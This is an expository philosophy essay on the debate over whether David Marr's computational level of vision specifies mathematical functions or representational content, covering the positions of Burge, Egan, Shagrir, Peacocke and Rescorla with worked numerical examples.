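# Whether Marr's computational level specifies mathematical functions or representational content

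## What Marr asked of a computational theory

David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist who studied human vision at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He held that fully understanding an information-processing system, such as a brain or a cash register, requires being able to state what it computes and why that computation suits its task. He called such a statement a computational theory, and its level of analysis is now generally known as the computational level. *Vision* (Marr, 1982), published after his death, gave the idea its standard form. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about what a computational theory contains. Some think it specifies a mathematical function, meaning a rule that pairs inputs with outputs, while others think it specifies what the system's internal states represent in the world, such as the edge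 of an object or the distance to a surface.

A short calculation shows why both answers are attractive. Suppose six light sensors in a row, pointed at a scene, give the readings 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. For each of the four inner sensors, we add the readings of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own. This gives 10 + 50 − 20 = 40 at the third position and 10 + 50 − 100 = −40 at the fourth.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
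|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | |

The results are second differences, the discrete version of the second derivative. They change sign between the third and fourth positions, where the light intensity jumps.

One can describe this process as arithmetic that takes in six numbers and gives out four. One can also describe it as a measurement of light, since the change of sign marks the place where the image brightens abruptly. If a dark object stands in front of a bright wall, the process is also a step towards finding the object's boundary. All of these descriptions may be true at once, but different circumstances would make them false. If the six readings come from thermometers, the arithmetic is still correct but the description in terms of light is wrong. If the jump comes from a shadow on a bare wall,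 the light measurement is still sound but there is no object boundary to find. The philosophical dispute is about which of these descriptions belongs to the computational theory.

### Three levels of understanding

Marr distinguished three levels at which one must understand any machine that carries out an information-processing task. Computational theory covers the goal of the computation, why it is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy for carrying it out. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns the inputs into the outputs. The level of hardware implementation covers the machine's physical parts.

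For the six readings, the computational theory would mention the second difference. One algorithm might subtract each reading from the next, giving 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, then do the same to those results, giving 0, 40, −40, 0. Another might apply the weights 1, −2, 1 at each position in a single step. Either algorithm could use decimal or binary notation and run on transistors or nerve cells.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, Marr and the physicist Tomaso Poggio proposed two different algorithms for stereopsis, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both algorithms were based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human observers persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain does not use their 1976 algorithm but roughly uses their 1979 one.

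Marr thought that both neuroscience and artificial intelligence had neglected this top level. Physiologists recorded from cells without asking what information the cells needed to extract, which he compared to studying bird flight by looking only at feathers. Programmers treated a program that performed a task as if it were a theory of the task. An earlier memo, *Representing Visual Information* (Marr, 1977), distinguished only two levels, "what is being computed and why" and how to carry out the computation. Marr's example was the Fourier transform, a mathematical operation that breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The theory of the transform belongs to the computational level, and the fast Fourier transform, one efficient way of computing it, belongs to the level of algorithms.

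That example favours the mathematical reading, because one can state the theory of the Fourier transform without mentioning anything physical. But it is a weak guide to the rest of Marr's work. The memo goes on to describe vision as a process that builds useful descriptions of the external world from images, and a theory of that process has to refer to the world at some point.

### The cash register

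The fullest statement of what a computational theory should contain is in a passage of *Vision* about a supermarket cash register. Marr wrote that the most abstract level of understanding is that of "what the device does and why". A cash register does arithmetic, so its theory starts with addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. The order of the numbers does not affect the sum (commutativity), and neither does their grouping (associativity). Adding zero changes nothing, and adding a number to its inverse gives zero. These properties do not depend on whether the notation is Arabic, Roman or binary, or on the procedure used for adding.

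It remains to explain why the machine adds the prices and does not, say, multiply them. Marr answered with four rules that any shopper would accept:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total.
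4. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr matched these rules with the properties of zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. He said it is a theorem that these four conditions define addition, so addition is the right computation for the job. Later writers divide such a theory into a "what" element, which specifies the computation, and a "why" element, which shows that the computation is appropriate.

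Marr's appeal to a theorem needs a qualification because the four conditions, taken as formal properties, describe a commutative group, and addition is only one of many operations that satisfy them. Another combines two prices x and y into the cube root of x³ + y³. Order and grouping don't affect the result, zero leaves every price unchanged, and −x cancels x. But a till that followed this rule would charge about $1.26 for two items costing a dollar each.

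The rule about piles does exclude such a till if we read it literally, as a rule about money. A customer who buys the two items separately pays $2 in all, so the total should also be $2 when they are bought together. Associativity alone does not capture this, because it leaves out the fact that separate payments add up in the ordinary way. So even in Marr's simplest case, the formal properties narrow down the operation but do not determine it without a fact about what the numbers stand for.

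Marr's theories of vision follow the same pattern as the example. The task is to derive properties of the world reliably from images of it. The constraints, which correspond to the shopper's four rules, have to be both strong enough to define a process and generally true of the physical world.

### Information and representation

In his summary of the three levels on page 24 of *Vision*, Marr wrote that the computational theory characterises a device's performance as a mapping "from one kind of information to another", defines the mapping's abstract properties and shows that it is adequate to the task. Information is ordinarily about something, so a theory that specifies which kinds of information a system takes in and gives out would seem to mention light, surfaces or whatever else the information concerns.

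Marr's definition of representation leaves the point open. He defines a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", along with a specification of how the system does so. Applying a representation to a particular thing gives a description of that thing. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The Arabic description makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary description does the same for powers of two. The choice of representation affects how easy a task is. One can see at a glance whether a binary numeral stands for a power of two, while multiplying in Roman numerals is laborious.

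Marr used "formal system" to mean only a set of symbols with rules for putting them together. But in the same passage he wrote that information-processing machines work by using symbols to stand for things, so both sides of the later dispute can find support there. The symbols stand for numbers in his numeral example and for the sounds of a symphony in his example of a musical score.

Marr also placed the choice of representation at the level of the algorithm, so the kind of information a system handles must differ from the notation it uses. For example, a theorist can state that the eye's photoreceptors deliver an array of light intensities without specifying how the nervous system encodes each value.

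### The formula for the retina

The computation that philosophers discuss most often is the filtering of an image at the start of vision, which Marr and Hildreth worked out in detail in *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980). An image contains changes of intensity at many scales, from the fine line of a scratch to the gradual border of a soft shadow, and no single filter suits them all. Marr and Hildreth therefore proposed blurring the image to a chosen degree and finding the places where its second derivative changes sign, which they called zero-crossings.

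In symbols, the filtered image is

∇²G ∗ I

Here I(x, y) is the light intensity at each point of the image. G is a Gaussian, a two-dimensional bell curve whose width σ sets the amount of blur. The sign ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces the value at each point with a weighted sum of the values around it. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions.

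One can blur the image and then apply the Laplacian, or apply the Laplacian to the Gaussian in advance and use the result as a single filter. The outcome is identical, since ∇²(G ∗ I) = (∇²G) ∗ I. Writing r for the distance from the centre of the filter, the weights of the combined filter are

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

They are negative at the center, reach zero at a distance of σ√2 from it, and are positive in a ring beyond that. The profile looks like an upside-down Mexican hat.

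The row of intensities gives a one-dimensional version. If the readings continue at 10 to the left and 50 to the right, a simple blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The row becomes 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. Its second differences at the four inner positions are 10, 10, −10, −10, so the change is gentler, but the sign still flips between the third and fourth positions. Applying the weights ¼, 0, −½, 0, ¼ to the original row gives the same four numbers in one step.

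Marr and Hildreth defended each part of the formula. The blur should limit the image to a narrow range of scales, but it should also average only nearby points, because the physical causes of intensity changes (creases, scratches, shadows) have definite locations. These requirements conflict, and the Gaussian balances them best. The Laplacian is the only second-order differential operator that does not depend on orientation, so using it avoids running separate filters in many directions. It places the zero-crossings accurately if intensity varies linearly along them, which Marr and Hildreth assumed is approximately true of blurred images. Where the variation is far from linear, the crossing shifts to one side.

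Marr believed that the retina computes this function. *In Defense of the Approach*, the closing chapter of *Vision*, is a conversation between Marr and an imaginary objector. In it, he says that the retina's X cells, which have a fairly sustained response to light, signal ∇²G ∗ I, and that its Y cells, which have a more transient response, signal the rate of change of ∇²G ∗ I over time. From a computational point of view, he says, this is "a precise specification of what the retina does" (p. 337). He knew that the retina also does other things, such as converting light into nervous signals and coping with a huge range of brightness.

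Marr compared the responses that the formula predicts with published physiological recordings for an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar, and judged the qualitative agreement very good. He and his colleagues had themselves identified the recorded cells as X cells. The comparison suggests that the filter resembles the cells, but it is not a quantitative test.

*In Defense of the Approach* sets the formula beside a cross-section of a retina and the circuit diagram of a silicon chip that Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories built to perform the same convolution. Marr describes all three as similar at the most general level of description of their function. The chip would perform that convolution on any signal of the right form, whatever the output was used for. If the formula fully describes what the retina does from a computational point of view, then a computational theory need not mention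 edges, or even light.

### The right to speak of edges

Yet Marr warns in *Vision* against stopping there. After explaining how to find zero-crossings, he says on page 68 that he has so far avoided the word "edge" because it has a partly physical meaning and suggests a real boundary, whereas a zero-crossing is only a place where a filter's output passes through zero. "We have no right to call these edges", he writes, or if we do have a right, we must say so and explain why. He regarded inferring the structure of the world from the structure of an image as the heart of visual perception.

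The jump from 10 to 50 in the row of readings might come from a change in illumination, in the distance or orientation of a surface, or in how much light the surface reflects. The second differences are the same in every case.

Marr justified going further by comparing filters of different widths. His spatial coincidence assumption was that if a zero-crossing appears at the same place and in the same orientation across a continuous range of filter sizes, a single physical phenomenon produced it. In the small example, the sign changes between the third and fourth positions both with and without the blur, which is the sort of agreement he had in mind. Even with this assumption, we can conclude only that the zero-crossing has a single physical cause, which could be the outline of a cup or the border of a shadow.

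The visual system combines zero-crossings in this way to produce what Marr called the raw primal sketch, a description made up of edges, bars, blobs and the points where lines end. He said it was the earliest description derived from an image in which the elements were likely to reflect physical reality directly. *In Defense of the Approach* criticises physiologists for skipping this work. They had described certain cells as blob detectors, although these cells also respond to a line, an edge or a pair of blobs. The same chapter says that a frog, strictly speaking, detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size rather than flies.

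These passages are hard to combine into one account of the computational level. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, the philosophers Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel observe that Marr never systematically explained the notion and that his remarks on it are often brief and somewhat vague. They suggest that the formula on page 337 answers the question of what the retina computes, and that the warning on page 68 shows that a computational theory must cover something further, which falls under the question of why.

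This fits both passages well. It fits page 24 less well, because there Marr uses the phrase "one kind of information to another" to characterise the device's performance, and lists the demonstration that the mapping suits the task separately. Marr's wording alone will probably not settle the question, so the argument has to depend on what his theories explain and how they classify the states of the visual system.

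### Function, vehicle, content and individuation

A function, in the mathematical sense, is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. For example, taking second differences is a function from rows of six numbers to rows of four. The word can also refer to a biological role, as in the function of a heart. When Marr remarks that the formula, the retina and the chip have a similar "function", he could mean either.

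Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, separates the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that has causal effects. In a circuit that processes the six readings, the vehicles might be voltages on wires. The circuit computes second differences if we can map its voltages to numbers so that input voltages standing for any given row cause output voltages standing for that row's second differences. Egan analyzes an adding machine the same way. The states that map to n and m cause it to enter the state that maps to n + m.

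Content is what the vehicle stands for, and Egan recognises two kinds. The mathematical content of the output voltage at the third position is the number 40. Its cognitive content is what it represents in the domain of the task, such as a sharp change in light or the edge of an object. If the circuit represents the border of a shadow as the edge of a cup, it misrepresents the scene, but the second differences it computes are still correct.

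To individuate states is to say what makes two of them the same kind of state in a theory. If an identical circuit were connected to thermometers along a metal rod, and they read 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the voltages and numbers would be the same as before, but the sign would now change where cold metal meets hot. The two circuits belong to the same kind if a theory individuates states by the function they help to compute, but to different kinds if it individuates them by cognitive content, because one circuit deals with light and the other with heat. One can accept that both sets of voltages have content and still ask whether a state with different content would be a different kind of computational state.

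Tyler Burge answers that it would, because he reads Marr's theory as classifying perceptual states by what they represent in the perceiver's normal surroundings. Egan answers that the theory classifies them by the mathematical function they help to compute, and that descriptions in terms of edges or depths link the mathematics to the abilities psychologists want to explain. Shagrir, in *Marr on computational-level theories* (2010), accepts that the "what" element specifies a mathematical function but argues that the "why" element explains why that function suits the task. He argues that it does this by showing that relations between the representing cells resemble mathematical relations in the outside world.

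## The case for representational content

Burge set out the content reading of Marr in "Individualism and Psychology" (1986). He argued against individualism, the thesis that a person's psychological kinds depend only on their intrinsic physical states, so that exact physical duplicates are always psychologically alike.

Burge had earlier attacked individualism with examples from everyday talk about beliefs, one of which Egan (1991) retells in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*. Burt believes he has arthritis in his thigh because he does not know that arthritis affects only joints. His physical duplicate lives in a community where people also use "arthritis" for a disease of the leg bones. The two men say the same words, but Burge holds that they have different beliefs because their words stand for different diseases.

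An individualist can reply that the case concerns how we report beliefs, which may differ from how a science of the mind would classify them. Burge used Marr's theory of vision to argue from a science rather than from belief reports.

### Burge's premises

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Marr's theory is about what visual states represent.
2. What these states represent depends on the physical things that normally cause them and to which they normally apply.
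3. If those things had regularly been different, the states would have represented something else, even if the perceiver's physical history had stayed the same.
4. The theory classifies at least some perceptual states by what they represent.
5. It therefore classifies them partly by the perceiver's surroundings, and individualism is false of the theory of vision.

Burge thought it evident from Marr's wording that the theory is about what visual states represent, and he treated it as unproblematic that the theory also classifies those states by what they represent. But a theory can describe what states represent and still classify them by other properties.

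As Shagrir points out in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, the conclusion follows directly from the premises that the theory classifies states by content and that content depends on normal causes. The claim about an unchanged physical history dramatises this conclusion. Burge supports that claim by imagining surroundings in which cracks replace shadows. Gabriel Segal accepted that the theory assigns content but denied that the content depends on the surroundings in this way.

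### Matching two images

Much of the support for Burge's premises comes from Marr's account of stereopsis. The visual system can work out an object's distance from its disparity, the difference between the positions of its images on the two retinas. But it must first match the spots in the two images that come from the same place on the object, which is hard when many spots look alike.

Suppose the left image contains four identical dots at positions 1 to 4, and the right image contains four more at positions 3 to 6. If every dot has exactly one partner, there are 24 ways to pair them. Two are shown here, with disparity defined as the right position minus the left.

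| Dot in the left image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner in pairing A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Disparity in pairing A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Partner in pairing B | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Disparity in pairing B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Pairing A places all the dots at about the same distance, as if they were on a wall, while pairing B places them alternately nearer and farther away. Marr's rules favour A. His uniqueness rule allows each element of one image at most one partner in the other, and his continuity rule requires disparity to vary smoothly almost everywhere. His compatibility rule allows two elements to match only if the same physical marking could have produced both, so a black dot cannot match a white one.

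These rules refer only to the elements of images, but Marr derived them from facts about matter. *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success* (Morton 1988) traces the uniqueness rule to the fact that a point on a surface can be in only one place at a time, and the continuity rule to the fact that matter is cohesive and forms separate objects with generally smooth surfaces. Shagrir adds the intermediate steps for continuity. The bumps on a surface are small compared with its distance from the viewer, and the boundaries of objects, where distance changes abruptly, take up only a small part of an image.

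Marr argued that if the images contain enough detail, a matching that satisfies the rules is physically correct. Four dots are too few to guarantee this. If we slide the pattern one more place, we pair 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6. This leaves one dot unmatched in each image but still satisfies both rules, with a disparity of 3 throughout.

A matching is physically correct when the paired elements come from the same place on a real surface. Marr's result is therefore about surfaces, although the rules are not. In a snowstorm, disparity changes abruptly from one flake to the next. A system that applied the continuity rule there would perform its usual computation but get many of the distances wrong.

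The account of motion that Marr adopted from Shimon Ullman has the same form. Ullman proved that three distinct views of four points that do not all lie in one plane are enough to determine their arrangement in space if the points belong to a rigid body. The proof works for any rigid body, but a visual system can rely on it only in an environment where most things are rigid.

Patricia Kitcher read Marr much as Burge did. In a passage from "Marr's Computational Theory of Vision" (1988) that Morton quotes, she argues that Marr needs facts about the environment to describe both the representations that the visual system produces and the constraints that it uses to resolve ambiguities in the image. She concludes that Marr's project violates methodological solipsism, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's rule that psychologists should describe mental processes only by the formal features of internal representations,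 and ignore what those representations refer to and whether they are true.

Morton agrees with Burge and Kitcher that facts about the environment shape Marr's theory. But he points out that the matching process cannot check whether its results are true, because it applies its rules to symbols whether or not those rules fit the world. Facts about matter explain why the process succeeds, and Morton thinks Kitcher fails to separate that explanation from the description of the process.

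The distinction is good, but it helps the individualist less than Morton supposes. He describes Marr's computational theory of stereopsis as essentially a proof that a matching that obeys the rules will be correct. If so, the facts about surfaces belong to the computational theory, and Morton can describe only the procedure without them.

Morton also argues that to explain misperception, we must allow a state to keep its content when its normal cause is absent, so content cannot depend on how states correlate with external conditions. This does not follow, because Burge ties content to what *normally* causes a state, which leaves room for an abnormal cause on a particular occasion. If shadows normally cause a state, it can still represent a shadow when a crack causes it.

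### Accuracy and illusion

Burge also argues from what vision science aims to explain. In 1986 he described its method as showing how the visual system solves the problem of arriving at accurate representations. In a 2014 interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, he said that the science explains how we perceive the world accurately, when we do, and under what conditions we experience illusions.

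Wallpaper with a repeating pattern can produce such an illusion. If the visual system matches one repeat of the pattern in the left eye with the neighbouring repeat in the right, the pattern seems to float in front of the wall or lie behind it. Similarly, in the four-dot example, a uniform disparity of 3 obeys Marr's rules just as well as a uniform disparity of 2, but it corresponds to a different distance.

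The internal process may run equally smoothly whether someone sees a wall's distance correctly or misjudges it. To call a visual state mistaken, we have to say what distance it represents and compare that with the wall's actual distance. A pattern of nerve impulses with no content can be unusual or harmful, but it cannot be inaccurate. So if the science of vision must explain accuracy, it must also explain content.

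Burge adds that purely neural explanations leave out how neural activity relates to the wider environment. He considers explanations that cite information or biological function too unspecific to replace those that cite content. A signal that rises as an object comes closer may carry information about the object's distance, the angle between the eyes and the positions of two retinal images. These correlations do not determine which of the three the signal misrepresents when someone looks at the wallpaper.

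In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Egan (1992) accepts that psychology should help explain why organisms succeed or fail in their surroundings, but she does not regard this as the main goal of computational theories. On her view, a computational theory describes a mechanism, and we explain success by adding facts about the environment in which it operates. She thinks this division also lets us see where the mechanism would stop being useful, since it would be the same in other environments.

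One could go further and replace accuracy with usefulness, saying that a matching of the wallpaper fails because the hand that follows it misses the wall, without mentioning what the visual state represents. Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) opposes such replacements. In the interview, Burge says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, he observes that an animal might benefit from a predator detector that goes off too often, if the false alarms also made the animal stronger and more agile. The detector would then be useful partly because of its errors.

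The example shows that accuracy and usefulness are different properties, but not that a computational theory has to explain accuracy. An individualist can still assign that task to the wider science of vision.

### What stays the same when the light changes

In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge gives a more general account of what makes a state perceptual, which distinguishes perception from the mere registration of stimulation. He counts a state as representational only when explaining it requires conditions of accuracy. An amoeba responds to light, and we could describe its states as accurate or inaccurate, but the description would add nothing to an explanation of its movements.

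He holds that perception begins with the perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent something as the same despite large changes in sensory stimulation. Suppose a sheet of white paper reflects 80 per cent of the light falling on it and a grey card reflects 40 per cent. In sunlight of strength 100, the paper sends 80 units to the eye and the card sends 40. In shade of strength 50, the paper sends 40 and the card sends 20.

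A signal of 40 could therefore come from a grey card in the sun or from white paper in the shade. Burge calls this kind of ambiguity, in which the same stimulation fits several possible causes, the underdetermination problem. Yet people usually see the paper as white in both sun and shade, although half as much light comes from it in the shade. Perceived shape and size are similarly constant. A plate still looks round from an angle, and a person walking away does not appear to shrink.

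Burge holds that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. They support the content reading because the states a constancy groups together need not share a stimulus. For example, white paper reflects different light to the eye in sun and in shade, but both perceptual states represent the paper's whiteness.

But a mathematical function can also group these perceptual states. If the visual system divides the signal from the paper by the signal from the card beside it, it gets 80 ÷ 40 = 2 in the sun and 40 ÷ 20 = 2 in the shade. A theorist could classify the resulting state by the number 2 without mentioning paper. Constancies show that perceptual states do not follow the raw stimulus, but further argument is needed to show that only content can group them.

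Burge also argues that explaining perception requires a notion of accuracy. Suppose the card is in the sun and the paper is in the shade, and both now send 40 units to the eye. The ratio is 1, so a system that relied on the ratio alone would represent two different surfaces as equally light. The system would have calculated the ratio correctly and still misperceived the surfaces, and a theory that stopped at the ratio would describe the whole calculation but leave out the illusion.

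The case for representational content does not require the visual system to represent its own rules, because the dispute concerns the states that those rules produce. Burge calls the regularities that lead from stimulation to perception "formation principles", and says that the visual system no more represents them than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. Egan likewise notes that Marr did not claim that the visual system explicitly represents its assumptions about rigid bodies or smooth surfaces.

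In the interview, Burge also says that perception tends to represent the sorts of properties that animals' ancestors interacted with when eating, mating and navigating, before they could represent anything. The perceiver must also be able to discriminate these properties. This makes it unlikely that a visual state represents a pattern on the retina or some entity a philosopher has contrived, and it supports the premise that content depends on the physical environment.

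### Explaining relations to the world

Christopher Peacocke also defended content, but he emphasized that psychology explains relations between people and objects. Suppose a woman sees a cup 40 centimetres in front of her and reaches for it. Her reaching is a relation between her and the cup, and so is her seeing how far away it is. Peacocke held that we need states with content to explain such facts. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (1994), he complained that the means of a purely formal theory of vision would not match its ends.

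Egan had already described a case that suggests how an individualist can answer. A company builds two physically identical answering machines. One, made for single people, says "I love you", and the other, sold to the Isle of View Hotel, says "Isle of View". Although the sounds are the same, the messages differ because the machines are used in different settings. It would be absurd to look for a difference inside the machines.

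We can treat the cup in the same way. An internal state causes the woman's arm to extend 40 centimetres, and the cup happens to be 40 centimetres away. Together, these facts entail that her hand reaches the cup, even if the internal state has no content. Egan defended theories of this sort in *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), arguing that a theory can classify states without reference to the environment and still account for the important features of psychological explanation.

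In *Computation as Involving Content* (1999), Peacocke replied that only explanations that cite content can answer certain questions about *how* a person does something. He also held that only these explanations support the right counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened in other circumstances), and that they have a generality that formal explanations lack.

If the woman had seen the cup ten centimetres farther to the left, she would have reached farther to the left. The explanation that pairs an arm movement with a cup's location covers only the actual case. To cover the others, we need to know which internal state would have occurred for each location, and how each state would have moved the arm. The whole pattern is a systematic correspondence between internal states and places. Peacocke can say that we are describing this correspondence when we say that the states represent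 places. An individualist can accept the correspondence and still classify each state by its internal role.

The generality of the content reading gives it further support. Marr held that stereopsis and motion both contribute to a single description of the distance and orientation of visible surfaces, which he called the 2½-D sketch. The two processes start from different data and carry out different calculations, but it makes sense to combine their results because both concern the same surfaces. A theory that classified states only by the calculation that produces them would omit this shared subject matter.

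Averaging the outputs of the two processes improves the result because both are estimates of the same distance. Defenders of the mathematical-function view can say that both outputs are numbers in a common format, which is all the next stage of processing needs. That is true of the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why averaging the numbers should improve the result.

### Bayesian models

Since Marr's time, many vision scientists have modelled perception as statistical inference. Michael Rescorla argues, in "Bayesian Perceptual Psychology" (2015) and elsewhere, that these models classify perceptual states by what they represent. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world and revises them using sensory input. The revised probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by the probability of the input if the hypothesis is true.

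For example, consider a grey disc that is brighter at the top than at the bottom. A bump under light from above would look like this, and so would a dent under light from below. Suppose bumps and dents are equally common, and light comes from above 80 per cent of the time. The probability that we are seeing a bump is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If we turn the picture upside down, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.8 for a dent. People do tend to see such discs as bumps in one position and dents in the other.

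According to Rescorla, the modeller identifies the hypotheses by the shapes and lighting conditions they represent. Assigning different shapes would give a different model, and the science as practised has no content-free way to specify the perceptual states involved. This extends Burge's argument beyond Marr to a theory built from the start around estimates of the environment.

A familiar reply is that the calculation would be the same if the hypotheses were about two urns of coloured balls, so one could say that the model specifies a function on probabilities and that "bump" and "dent" are labels for its arguments. Rescorla's observation about how scientists identify the hypotheses does not rule this out. However, the reply has trouble accounting for the figure of 0.8 for light from above. The calculation can take that number as given, but a scientist who asks why a visual system should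 have that expectation will answer that sunlight comes from above.

### From description to classification

All of these arguments must infer how scientists' theories classify states from how scientists describe them. The philosopher Brian Loar devised two cases, which Egan discusses, that show how description and classification can differ in the psychology of belief.

In one example, Paul believes he has arthritis in his ankles. On a visit to Paris he hears of a disease called "arthrite", does not realise that this is French for arthritis, and decides that he has that as well. The only natural description of what he believes is that he has arthritis in his ankles. Yet he has two beliefs, because they interact differently with his other beliefs. If he thinks in English that aspirin helps arthritis, he will take it for what he calls "arthritis" but not for what he calls "arthrite".

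In the other case, we find a diary entry that says the water is too rough for swimming. We do not know whether its writer lived on Earth or on an imaginary planet where a different liquid fills the lakes. Strictly, the writer's belief would need a different description on each planet. But we can explain why the writer stayed on the shore without knowing which description is right.

Loar's cases do not show that vision science works this way, but they do show that Burge cannot simply infer its classifications from its vocabulary. Egan presses this point, arguing that Burge treats everything Marr says about visual processes as part of the theory, when some of it is exposition meant to help readers. Physicists make the same distinction, she argues, and Niels Bohr used familiar notions to present his theory of the atom because readers could grasp them more easily than a purely formal account.

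Egan suggests two further reasons for Marr to describe states by their content. Doing so lets him show how the visual system copes with its actual environment. It also lets him show that his theory answers the question he began with, since people ask how we see the shapes of things, not how we compute a function on numbers. In her view, Marr could have had all three reasons without making content part of the theory.

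Egan bases the charge on Marr's text, which repeatedly calls the primal sketch a description of an image, whereas Burge takes its elements to stand for features of the physical scene. The text partly supports her, though Marr also thought that these elements were likely to reflect physical reality. But Burge's argument requires only that the theory classify *some* states by content, and the 2½-D sketch is a better candidate. Egan herself describes it as representing the depth and orientation of visible surfaces.

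The best reply to the claim that content is only exposition is that content helps explain how stereopsis succeeds and fails, whereas the picture of electrons as little planets adds nothing comparable to Bohr's theory. If we drop that picture, Bohr's equations still predict the light that hydrogen emits. If we drop distance from the theory of stereopsis, the rules still predict which elements the visual system will match, but we can no longer state Marr's result that the matching is correct, or say what goes wrong in front of the wallpaper.

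Egan could accept this and still place the explanation of success outside the computational theory proper. In 1991 she concluded that whether a psychological theory is individualistic depends on its goals, and that Marr's goal was to characterise the mechanisms behind our visual abilities. Marr stated his goal more broadly. In a passage of *Vision* that Morton quotes, he praised the psychologist James Gibson for seeing that the problem of perception is to recover "valid" properties of the external world from sensory information. He also criticised Gibson for underestimating how hard that is and neglecting the processing it requires.

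Marr wanted to explain both an achievement and the process behind it. We need content to state the achievement, since recovering a valid property of the world means representing it accurately. But a theory can define its goal by content and still classify the steps towards that goal by the functions they compute. The fact that vision science explains accuracy doesn't exclude this possibility. Burge also needs to show that the science would classify two processes as different if they computed the same function but represented different things.

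## The case for a mathematical function

Frances Egan argues that two mechanisms that compute the same mathematical function by the same algorithm are the same mechanism from a computational point of view, even if they are in different environments. She made the case in papers of 1991 and 1992 and in *Computation and Content* (1995), and stated the conclusion briefly in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999).

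Both sides had mostly assumed that a psychological state has its content essentially, meaning that a state with a different content would be a different kind of state. Individualists who accepted this needed narrow content, which all physical duplicates share, and had trouble saying what it was. In 1992 Egan rejected the assumption. If computational states do not have their contents essentially, two physical duplicates can be in the same computational state while representing different things. She can therefore agree with Burge that perceptual content usually depends on the environment and still deny that Marr's theory classifies states by their content.

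### Two mappings and an adding machine

Egan uses two mappings to describe computation. The realization function groups a device's physical states into computational states, and the interpretation function pairs those computational states with the things they stand for.

Consider a box with two input wires and one output wire, in which the output voltage is roughly the sum of the input voltages. Each input is always close to 0, 1 or 2 volts. The realization function ignores small differences. It counts any voltage close to 0 as state A, any voltage close to 1 as state B, and so on up to 4 volts, which is state E. Inputs of 1.1 and 1.9 volts count as B and C, and so do inputs of 0.9 and 2.1 volts. Either way, the output is about 3 volts, which is D. This table gives the output for every pair of inputs:

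| | Second input A | Second input B | Second input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input A | A | B | C |
| First input B | B | C | D |
| First input C | C | D | E |

So far the description contains only letters for groups of voltages, and no numbers. The interpretation function supplies the numbers by pairing A with 0, B with 1, C with 2, D with 3 and E with 4. Every entry in the table then becomes a sum. For example, the step from B and C to D becomes 1 + 2 = 3.

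Egan calls the computational states symbols, which implies that someone could interpret them. But the realization function alone makes a state the symbol B, and the state would still be B if nobody had paired it with a number. In lecture slides, Egan (2018) allows that the states could be characteristic patterns of activity across a whole network, rather than something as simple as voltages on a wire.

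The interpretation also has to be fairly direct. In the box, the voltages determine the sum. We could assign numbers to the successive states of a brick wall so that they always gave correct sums, but we would have to do the adding ourselves to know which number to assign next.

### Why physical duplicates compute alike

Now suppose we build a second, identical box. A shop uses one box to add up dollars, and a warehouse uses the other to add up kilograms. Because the boxes are physically identical, any way of grouping the voltages of one also applies to the other. Egan infers that there can be no computational reason to say that one box is in state D and the other is not. The two boxes are therefore computational duplicates, although D stands for three dollars in the shop and three kilograms in the warehouse. The same reasoning applies to two physically identical visual systems.

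The argument depends heavily on what counts as a computational reason. Because the two boxes are physically identical, the same groupings are available for both, but a theorist need not choose the same one for each. If the warehouse box controlled an alarm that responded only to outputs above 2.5 volts, a theorist might sensibly group its outputs into two states. To rule this out, Egan needs a reason for describing the box without regard to its surroundings.

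Egan's reason is that computational theories aim to characterise the mechanisms behind cognitive capacities. Moving a mechanism doesn't change it, so its description shouldn't change either. In her 1991 version of the argument, we imagine moving a person whose vision fits Marr's theory to a place where, on Burge's account, the person's visual states would have different contents. If the theory classified states by content, it would no longer be true of that person. Egan finds this implausible, because nothing about how the person sees has changed.

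One might object that Marr told scientists to study problems rather than mechanisms. He criticised Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who modelled thinking with systems of if–then rules, for studying a mechanism. Egan replies that a mechanism can be described as abstractly as we like, and that all three of Marr's levels help to describe it. This answers Marr's complaint about physiologists better than his complaint about Newell and Simon, whose rules were already abstract. But Marr also said that studying problems would unravel the mechanisms that research like theirs was trying to reach, which suggests that he ultimately wanted to understand mechanisms.

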